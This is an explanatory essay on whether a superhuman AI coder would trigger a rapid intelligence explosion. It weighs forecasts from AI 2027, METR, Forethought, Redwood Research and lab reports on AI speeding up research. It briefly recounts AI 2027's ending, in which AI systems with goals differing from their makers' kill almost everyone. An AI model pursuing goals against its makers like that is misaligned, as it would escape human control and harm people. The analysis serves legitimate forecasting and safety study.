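# The superhuman coder and the argument for a rapid intelligence explosion

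## The argument in outline and the background it needs

A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do every coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast, accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. Many people who forecast AI expect a superhuman coder to lead to an intelligence explosion fairly quickly. The *Timelines Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop, says a substantial speed-up is likely once such a coder exists. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes economic models in which automated AI research produces many years of progress in months.

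The idea is older than the coder. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good started from a machine that already beat humans at every intellectual task. The newer argument starts from much less, a machine that is extremely good at programming, so it needs more steps to get to the same place. There are four:

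1. An AI company builds a system that codes better and faster than its best engineers.
2. Implementation, the work of turning a research idea into working code and a running experiment, stops holding research back. AI software therefore improves faster.
3. The faster progress soon yields AI that can do the rest of a researcher's job as well, including deciding what to study.
4. AI systems now improve AI systems, and each generation is better at the work than the last. This outruns diminishing returns, the tendency of new improvements to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

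In late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and the dispute is over what follows from that.

The argument can fail at several steps, with different results. If coding was never the main constraint on research, the laboratories get very cheap code and roughly the progress they would have had anyway. If coding was the main constraint but AI never learns to choose good research questions, progress jumps to a faster pace but doesn't keep accelerating. Even if AI learns the whole job, the explosion could still fail, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this last point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They roughly calculate that the feedback from AI into AI research is not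 yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

People who accept all four steps can still disagree about how big the explosion would be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year. It gives about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

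"Recursive self-improvement" commonly means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. The phrase has caused confusion. METR (2026) notes that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for a process that involves no humans, or for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up. In the broadest of these senses, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years.

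### How a laboratory improves a model

The importance of faster coding depends on what AI researchers spend their time doing. Developing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, involves a great many decisions about data, design and training method, and researchers settle many of them by experiment.

For example, a researcher might notice that, late in training, the company's model already predicts much of its training text almost perfectly. The model probably learns little from those passages, so the company might be able to skip them and use the computing power on harder text.

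This is one of perhaps twenty ideas the team could test this month, and there aren't enough chips for all of them, so the team has to choose. The researcher argues for the filter because testing it takes little compute and it would reduce the compute needed for every later training run. The next step is to write a program that scores each passage by how well a small model predicts it, drops the easy ones, and sends the rest to several hundred chips fast enough to keep them all busy. The first version crashes. The second runs to the end but drops short passages whether they are easy or not, because of a scoring mistake that takes two days to find.

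The team then trains two small models, one on all the text and one on the filtered text, and waits four days. The filtered model reaches the same accuracy with 10% less computing power. That could be luck, or the filter may have removed easy-looking arithmetic that the model needed to keep training on, so that a better average score hides worse mathematics. The researcher checks, finds a small loss in mathematics, judges it tolerable and asks for a bigger test. The saving is 6% at ten times the size and 5% at a hundred times, and the company adds the filter to the recipe for its next large training run.

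| Step | In the example | Does a superhuman coder take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Picking the filter out of twenty ideas | No |
| Coding | Writing the program that scores and drops passages | Yes |
| Debugging | Fixing the crash and the lost short passages | Yes |
| Running | Four days of training on the chips | Only launching and watching the runs |
| Reading the result | Deciding whether the 10% is real and worth the cost | No |
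| Scaling up | Repeating the test at ten and a hundred times the size | The code, but neither the chips nor the decision to go on |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. A superhuman coder may have it, but the definition doesn't require it, so forecasters treat the two separately. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the group behind AI 2027, has a stage for automating coding, then one for automating research taste, and only then the intelligence explosion.

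A superhuman coder takes over roughly the steps that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, classes as engineering in its own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering, and deciding which experiments to run and interpreting them as research. By the company's account, Claude in mid-2026 could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still fell well short of them at choosing goals. Anthropic also thinks choosing goals may matter less than it seems, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a coder takes over a large part of the work that moves the field forward. Anthropic is describing its own product, though researchers outside the company could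 recognise the description.

Many promising results from small models don't hold up in larger ones. In one Anthropic safety project, Claude-based agents designed every experiment. They did very well on small models, but the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size the company sells. A superhuman coder can therefore run more small experiments without making them better predictors of what happens at large scale.

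The time spent waiting for experiments also matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research as a partnership that needs both researchers, who supply ideas and code, and chips, which run the tests that show which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that never directly shaped a released model. A superhuman coder does not add to the computing power available for testing ideas, called experiment compute, and can at most write code that wastes less of it.

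### Training compute, software progress and effective compute

The filter saved 5%. To see what such savings add up to, it helps to separate the two sources of AI progress.

One source of progress is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with two early OpenAI language models. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code. The other source is software progress, which is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods on the same computing power. Software here covers the filter, the basic design of the network, the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and the surrounding programs that let a model use a web browser.

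A company can use a gain in efficiency to get a model of the same quality for less money, or a better model for the same money. Because efficiency gains can improve models, as extra compute does, researchers often put both on a single scale called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has more chips and trains a new model with 300 units. Its researchers have also improved its methods so that each unit does the work of three old ones. The new model's effective compute is 300 × 3 = 900 units, meaning it is about as good as a model trained with 900 units using last year's methods. Effective compute has grown ninefold in a year, with chips and software each contributing a factor of three.

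The numbers are invented but not far from real ones. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that compute roughly triples each year. For software, Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from about 3x a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to 10x a year for all methods together. They also report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is roughly 2.5x a year.

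Poor data explains only part of that wide spread. One of the estimates they cite has efficiency growing 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x for the largest, so there may be no single rate. Some improvements also don't look like compute savings at all. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to converse and giving it a simple interface. Forethought gives this as an example of progress that nobody knows how to measure. Effective compute is therefore a convenient but incomplete measure of progress.

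### Three different speeds

Discussions of AI speeding up AI development use many multipliers, and a "2x" in one place often measures something different from a "2x" in another. There are three quantities to distinguish.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers' own work would have to go to match what they get done with AI help. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains it with a hypothetical trade in which a company gives up all AI assistance and in return its technical staff do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. If the company would be indifferent between four-times-faster staff and the AI it has now, its labour uplift is 4. Labour uplift is already smaller than the speed-up on coding alone. As Kwa points out, eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research,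 because coding is only part of the job.

The software multiplier is how many times faster software progress goes with AI help than without it. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calls this the "AI R&D progress multiplier". The multiplier is normally smaller than labour uplift because the faster staff still share the same chips. The team in the example could have code ready for all twenty of its ideas by the end of the week and still have enough chips to run only a few. People can use the extra time to design better tests and waste fewer runs, but four times the labour still produces less than four times the progress.

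Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before. When AI help for researchers is the only change, overall acceleration is smaller than the software multiplier, because part of progress comes from bigger training runs, and faster research doesn't make those grow any faster. In the earlier example, a company's effective compute tripled twice in a year, once from software and once from chips. With a software multiplier of 2, software triples efficiency twice in the year, while chips still triple compute once. Effective compute then triples three times instead of twice, reaching 2,700 units instead of 900, so overall progress is 1.5 times as fast.

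Redwood Research gives rough estimates for the whole sequence. A labour uplift of 4 would speed up software progress by a factor of about 2.15. Redwood guesses that software accounts for two-thirds of progress, which would make the overall acceleration about 1.75. It considers these constants quite uncertain, and other plausible values change the results considerably.

The order can also change when something besides AI help changes. A company that buys many more chips for experiments will see its software improve faster than AI assistance alone could explain, and a measurement of overall acceleration will include that gain. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building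 AI* (2026). That figure includes all causes, so it is not a labour uplift of 2.

Experts can seem to disagree when they are measuring different things. Kwa guesses that a 2x speed-up would take a labour uplift of about 3.5, while Redwood Research gives about 5.3. Both figures come from the same formula, but Kwa's 2x is a software multiplier and Redwood's is an overall acceleration.

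## What a superhuman coder is and how the argument is usually stated

In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic put numbers on "much faster and more cheaply" because the phrase is too loose to forecast with. By their definition, a company has a superhuman coder once it could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 AI agents for each of its human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes a task, not how fast it reasons or types, so a job that takes the best engineer a month would take the agent a day.

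For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 agents with the combined output of 180,000 copies of its best engineer. The company can use the other 95% of its compute for training and experiments.

A superhuman coder must be able to do any coding that comes up in AI research, in any researcher's specialism. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the skills that AI systems still lacked in early 2025. An agent must be able to change more than 20,000 lines in a codebase of over half a million. It must work from a vague description, without ready-made tests to check its code, and handle several projects that depend on one another, such as a training pipeline and the analysis of its output.

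The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them, so a system could meet it with no research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as a median researcher at a leading company. In the main case in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a company that has just reached the milestone still relies on elite human scientists, who direct large teams of agents.

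### The later milestones

AI 2027 has three more milestones after the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project revised all the definitions for its December 2025 model and added a milestone for general ability.

| Milestone | April 2025 definition | December 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, later automated coder | Codes as well as the best engineer, at 30 times the speed, with 30 agents per research engineer | Alone, matches the company's whole human coding staff working without AI |
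| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same speed and numbers | Matches a staff whose every member has the research taste of the best one, and is also an automated coder |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | The same, with a different way of measuring the gap |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | None | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
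| Superintelligence | Is twice as far above the best professional as the best is above the median, at every cognitive task | The same, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

"Twice as far above" depends on how you measure distance. The April 2025 definition compares the value of researchers' work, measured in ratios. If the best researcher is worth four median ones, a superintelligent AI researcher is worth sixteen of the best. The December definition uses rarity. Suppose the company's best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one researcher in 160 reaches. The AI then has to be 7.5 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one in 30 trillion would reach. There aren't that many people, so the team imagines drawing researchers from parallel Earths. Nobody could check a real system against this standard, and its main use is to mark a point in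 a model.

An AI counts as top-expert-dominating if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though it need not do them all at once.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone of its own by building an automated AI research intern, which Turing Post describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. As with a superhuman coder, people still choose the research questions. But the description doesn't specify a minimum speed or number of copies, so a company could have such an intern long before it had a superhuman coder.

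### What the change to an automated coder does

The automated coder is a weaker milestone, because it drops the requirement to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it in plain terms as the point where the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Many engineers already refuse to work without AI, but that is a lower bar, because they may still be doing something that the AI can't.

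The forecasters expect an automated coder to do much more than double a company's coding, even though on its own it only equals the existing staff. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, guessed that AI would be speeding up coding about 20-fold by the time it reached the automated coder milestone.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. A project has twenty parts, each of which takes the staff a day. The AI finishes nineteen of them in an hour but needs almost twenty days for the last one. Alone, the AI and the staff each take about twenty days. If the AI does the nineteen and the staff do the last one, the project takes about a day. This reasoning matches what Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He expects that by the time AI can fully replace a human coder, it will be much better than humans at most of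 the tasks.

The new definition makes the first step of the argument easier to accept, because a company will reach an automated coder sooner than a superhuman coder. But the company will then have much less coding labour than 180,000 top engineers would supply, which makes the later steps harder to support.

It also makes forecasts harder to compare. Lifland's median date went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for an automated coder. The automated coder is the easier milestone, so the delay was longer than two years.

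By November 2026 the team had changed its headline milestone again, to the superhuman AI researcher (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This milestone is reached roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A forecast of that date already includes the time needed to get from automating coding to automating the rest of AI research.

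### How careful readers have misread the milestones

The superhuman coder has to match a workforce with 30 copies of every human engineer, all working 30 times as fast. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, and he misunderstood this definition. He thought the AI needed 30 copies running at 30 times human speed just to equal an ordinary human workforce, which would make the automated coder the stronger system. Lifland explained that the copying and speeding up apply to the humans in the comparison.

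Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, made a more consequential mistake in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He assumed that a "superhuman AI researcher" was superhuman only at the tasks of someone with that job title. Making a better model also involves collecting data, building tests and creating training environments. Newman expected some of this work to fall outside the definition, and argued that the parts of AI development that AI couldn't speed up would limit overall progress.

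Commenters told him that the definitions rule this out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested reading each milestone as a statement about the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman coder has to beat all research engineers at every engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise delay the rest. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the same across all of AI research.

In a published correction, Newman withdrew his expectation that tasks still left to humans would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. He still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong.

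Newman came to think that a superhuman coder, on the intended reading, would have to be close to a general human-level AI. If so, getting from there to the rest of a researcher's job might not take long, but only because most of the difficulty lies in building the coder. I think this shows a trade-off in the argument. A stricter definition makes it safer to say that major consequences would follow once a system meets it, but harder to say that such a system is near. Someone who uses the strict definition to argue for an explosion and a loose one to argue that the coder is almost here has not supported either claim.

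### From Good to the podcasts

Good's 1965 argument is three sentences long, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* quotes nearly all of it. Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument doesn't mention programming or the possibility that better designs get harder to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea in the 2000s and 2010s, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

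In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Huge numbers of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Unlike Good, Aschenbrenner discussed possible obstacles, including scarce compute for experiments and ideas that get harder to find. But he predicts the automated researcher by extending trends, so his argument doesn't require a superhuman coder to speed up research first.

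*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the whole argument as a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It came out on 3 April 2025, after more than a year of work, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. AI then improves AI so quickly that the company goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

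The story has two endings. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the race with China continues, and AI systems whose goals differ from their makers' kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and ends up with AI that does what its makers intend. Lifland told AXRP that the team had also tried to write a good ending that allowed much more time for safety work, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

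Lifland says the computing forecast published with AI 2027 came early and fed into the story. The forecasts for coding and for what follows it came later, when moving events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, and they mostly explain the authors' reasoning. The year in the title was the one the authors considered most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, starts with what the company has seen internally and makes more cautious claims about where it leads. It describes three possible futures, in which progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people keep choosing the direction, or AI builds its own successors. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the second future is probably where things are heading. It writes "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement, and adds that reaching it is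 not inevitable. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing in all this and also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

News coverage left out much of the caution. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) calls recursive self-improvement "the likely next step", but it quotes Jack Clark, one of the piece's two authors, as saying only that AI systems "could become capable enough". Scientific American wrote that AI may be "on the cusp" of recursive self-improvement.

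Other popular versions cover different parts of the argument:

- **Coding falls first.** In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called software engineers "the first domino" in a post that spread widely. As Vredenburgh and Wong summarise it, once AI masters coding, all other knowledge work follows. This is a claim about skills and jobs, and it could be true without any explosion.
- **Engineers stop typing.** Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, said on a podcast that the title "software engineer" would start to go away. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code had by then written all of his code for months. That is evidence about coding and nothing later in the chain.
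- **An army of researchers.** Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes thousands or millions of automated researchers, where today perhaps a few dozen people drive the biggest advances. The Future of Life Institute explains where the copies would come from: training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it. Both descriptions begin after AI has learned the whole job.
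- **Code that improves itself.** Scientific American moves from Good's runaway machine to coding agents that work alone for an hour or more, one of which built a website while the writer was out walking. Building a website doesn't make the agent any better at building agents.

The table shows which of the four steps each version includes.

| Version | AI codes better than the best engineers | Research speeds up | AI learns the rest of the job | AI improving AI outruns diminishing returns |
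|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No | Starting point | Claims the explosion, ignores diminishing returns |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No | No | Yes, from trends | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Partly | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Coding falls first | Yes | No | Yes, and other jobs too | No |
| Engineers stop typing | Partly | No | No | No |
| An army of researchers | No | No | Starting point | Claims the explosion |
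| Code that improves itself | Partly | No | No | Suggests the explosion |

Investors have started to fund the idea in the last column. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Its investors take the idea seriously, but they may only be betting on a small chance of a huge return.

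### Three claims of different strength

People who say that AI coding will accelerate AI may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that it speeds up research at all, which is true as long as coding takes up some of researchers' time and AI saves some of that time. By late 2026, it is hard to find anyone who disagrees with this.

A stronger claim is that a superhuman coder speeds up research several-fold. For that to be true, either coding has to be a large part of what holds research back, or researchers have to find a way to turn enormous amounts of code into better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast as with humans alone.

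The strongest claim is that AI coding sets off a self-sustaining explosion. AI 2027 gives multipliers of 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. Of these systems, only the superhuman coder might be good at nothing but coding. So even in AI 2027, most of the explosion comes from AI that can do much more than code, and the coder makes that AI arrive sooner.

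A company that becomes five times faster and stays at that speed does ten years of work every two years. This would be extraordinary, but an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. Evidence for a several-fold speed-up therefore leaves the strongest claim, that progress would keep accelerating, mostly unsettled.

Anthropic blurs this distinction when it writes that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research taste. Its reason is that each researcher can now direct far more work than before. That explains why research got faster, but not why it would keep speeding up.

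### "AI writes 90% of the code"

The most common shortcut in popular versions of the argument is to treat AI's share of the code as its share of the research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and its leaders have put the figure at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Tom's Hardware summed up the report in one sentence that goes from the 80% figure to humans being unable to control AI, without addressing who decides what to study.

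Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 16 of them writing and fixing code and the other 24 choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 90% of the code and the researcher needs only four hours to give it instructions and check its work, the same research takes 28 hours, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. If AI instead did 90% of all the research work, the researcher would have four hours of work left, and the research could go ten times as fast.

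The share of code written by AI can also rise without engineers handing over any of their work. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of tools that nobody would otherwise have made, AI writes 90% of the code. The tools may be useful, but the engineers are doing everything they did before. Some of this happens at Anthropic, where Claude builds exploratory tools and fixes old problems that people had kept putting off.

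Cherny likewise still had a job even though Claude Code wrote all of his code, because someone had to decide what the code should do.

A better reason to take the 90% seriously is Anthropic's view that most progress comes from incremental work rather than big new ideas. That may well be right, but it can't be confirmed by counting lines, because the count would be the same whether AI had saved researchers most of their week or only an afternoon. Telling those apart requires measuring how long the same work takes without AI.

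## How much AI speeds up coding and research work today

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity, and the result surprised almost everyone involved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, and had contributed to them for five years on average.

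Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of two hours or less, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. People using AI may write longer code or split one job into several, which could make AI look more helpful in a study that counted lines or finished jobs. This study instead measured hours spent on tasks listed before the coin flip. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of the time.

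The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The models are long out of date, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers also knew their projects very well, which probably left less for AI to add. The gap between their own estimates and METR's measurements is still relevant, because many later figures on AI speed-ups are self-reported.

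### Why the trial became hard to run

In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) followed 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, through more than 800 tasks. This time the developers were faster with AI, though not by a clear margin.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
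| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second set of numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users never signed up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

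A trial can understate how much AI speeds up work if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer leaves the two big tasks out of the trial, the total falls only from 40 hours to 36, and the trial finds a saving of 10%.

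It also became harder to measure how many hours each task took, because developers had started running several AI agents at once and doing other work while they waited.

METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own employees working with Claude Code in January 2026, and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times the time actually spent for one employee to about 13 times for another. METR treats these figures as an upper limit on the productivity gain, because they cover only work that employees chose to give to Claude Code, and nobody would have bothered to do some of that work by hand.

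### What the laboratories report

AI companies have much better data than any outsider because they can see every line of code and every agent session, but most of what they publish measures activity.

At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic gives the baseline for the 8-times figure as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another, which makes little difference if output only rose sharply late in 2025. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from Anthropic's updated stock-market filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions in September.

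Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does, which bears more directly on the argument for a rapid intelligence explosion. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents this as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then rated each kind on a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone.

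By this rating, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work. Claude did none of the work entirely alone.

A minor weakness is that Claude graded Claude's work, and a company's internal messages probably cover some kinds of work better than others. A bigger limitation is that the scale measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Claude could lead a task that takes as long as before because everyone is waiting for a training run. Still, sloppy grading alone can't easily explain an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months, as long as the grading stayed the same.

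In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated research intern, meeting a target it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's definition of such an intern includes the ability to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June, the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

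Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. An internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help had become much quieter. High-level planning still made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

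### What eight times as much code is worth

In a note called "Because 8 ≈ e²", Kwa calculates that engineers who produce eight times as much code get a labour uplift of about 2.8 in their research.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI now lets them produce eight times as much code but doesn't help with anything else. A standard economic formula raises the increase in code to the power of coding's original share of their time, so the overall uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because each extra program is less useful than the last if researchers do no extra thinking to go with it.

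That formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input (here, code) can make up for a lack of another (here, everything else researchers do). Nobody knows the true value for AI research, but Kwa shows that it hardly matters, because researchers also change how they spend their time.

Researchers who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week might now produce eight times as much code with AI. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is not much use without extra thinking, so they cut coding to about seven hours, and AI must have made each of those hours 23 times as productive. If the elasticity is 2, extra code is a good substitute for other work, so they code for 33 hours, and AI only has to make each hour 4.8 times as productive. The labour uplift is similar, at 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second, because the larger speed-up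 applies to fewer hours.

The close agreement is a mathematical accident. To a first approximation, the effect of the elasticity cancels out when output has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close to that. But 45 is not. Putting Anthropic's third-quarter figure into the same formulas gives a much wider spread:

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of week spent coding, at 8x code | Labour uplift at 8x | Share of week spent coding, at 45x code | Labour uplift at 45x |
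|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.75 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.83 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 83% | 2.91 | 96% | 12.2 |

The top and bottom rows for 45x look unrealistic, since Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to spend either 4% or 96% of their time on code. But we can no longer tell an uplift of 4 from an uplift of 12 by counting code, and would have to measure how engineers spend their week.

All of these estimates also treat a line of code in 2026 as being worth as much as a line in 2024, and it probably isn't. Kwa gives several reasons:

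- **AI writes longer code.** In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, eight times the lines becomes 4.4 times the real output, and the uplift falls to about 2.
- **Some of the code is barely useful.** Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for the sake of one quick check. Nobody would have done that by hand.
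- **AI helps least where mistakes are expensive.** If it speeds up important code much less than throwaway code, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- **People enjoy it.** Researchers may write code with AI because it is fun, even when another hour of thinking would be worth more.

Anthropic's example of four years of work at least partly fits the second reason. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were worth having, but the company had never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so they shouldn't count as four years of labour gained.

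Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Longer code can't explain most of the growth in Anthropic's code output, since AI was already writing most of the company's code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. Kwa's estimate also fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still "well short" of doubling its overall pace, since even an uplift of 2.83 would make software progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

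Redwood Research was more sceptical in October 2025, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of that code would have very little value. One reader objected that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of the code they merge. That is a fair response to concerns about quality, but well-written code can still have little value. Quality was also a problem, at least early in 2026. METR's *Notes* report that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. Many Anthropic staff thought that Claude's code had caught up with human code by the middle of the year.

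The 8x figure is also a problem for the sceptical view that coding and the rest of research have to go together in fixed proportions. If they did, and coding took up half the week, even infinitely fast coding would free only that half for other work. Researchers could then do twice as much research, and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much, so either extra code is of some use on its own or they are wasting most of it.

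### What staff say about their own work

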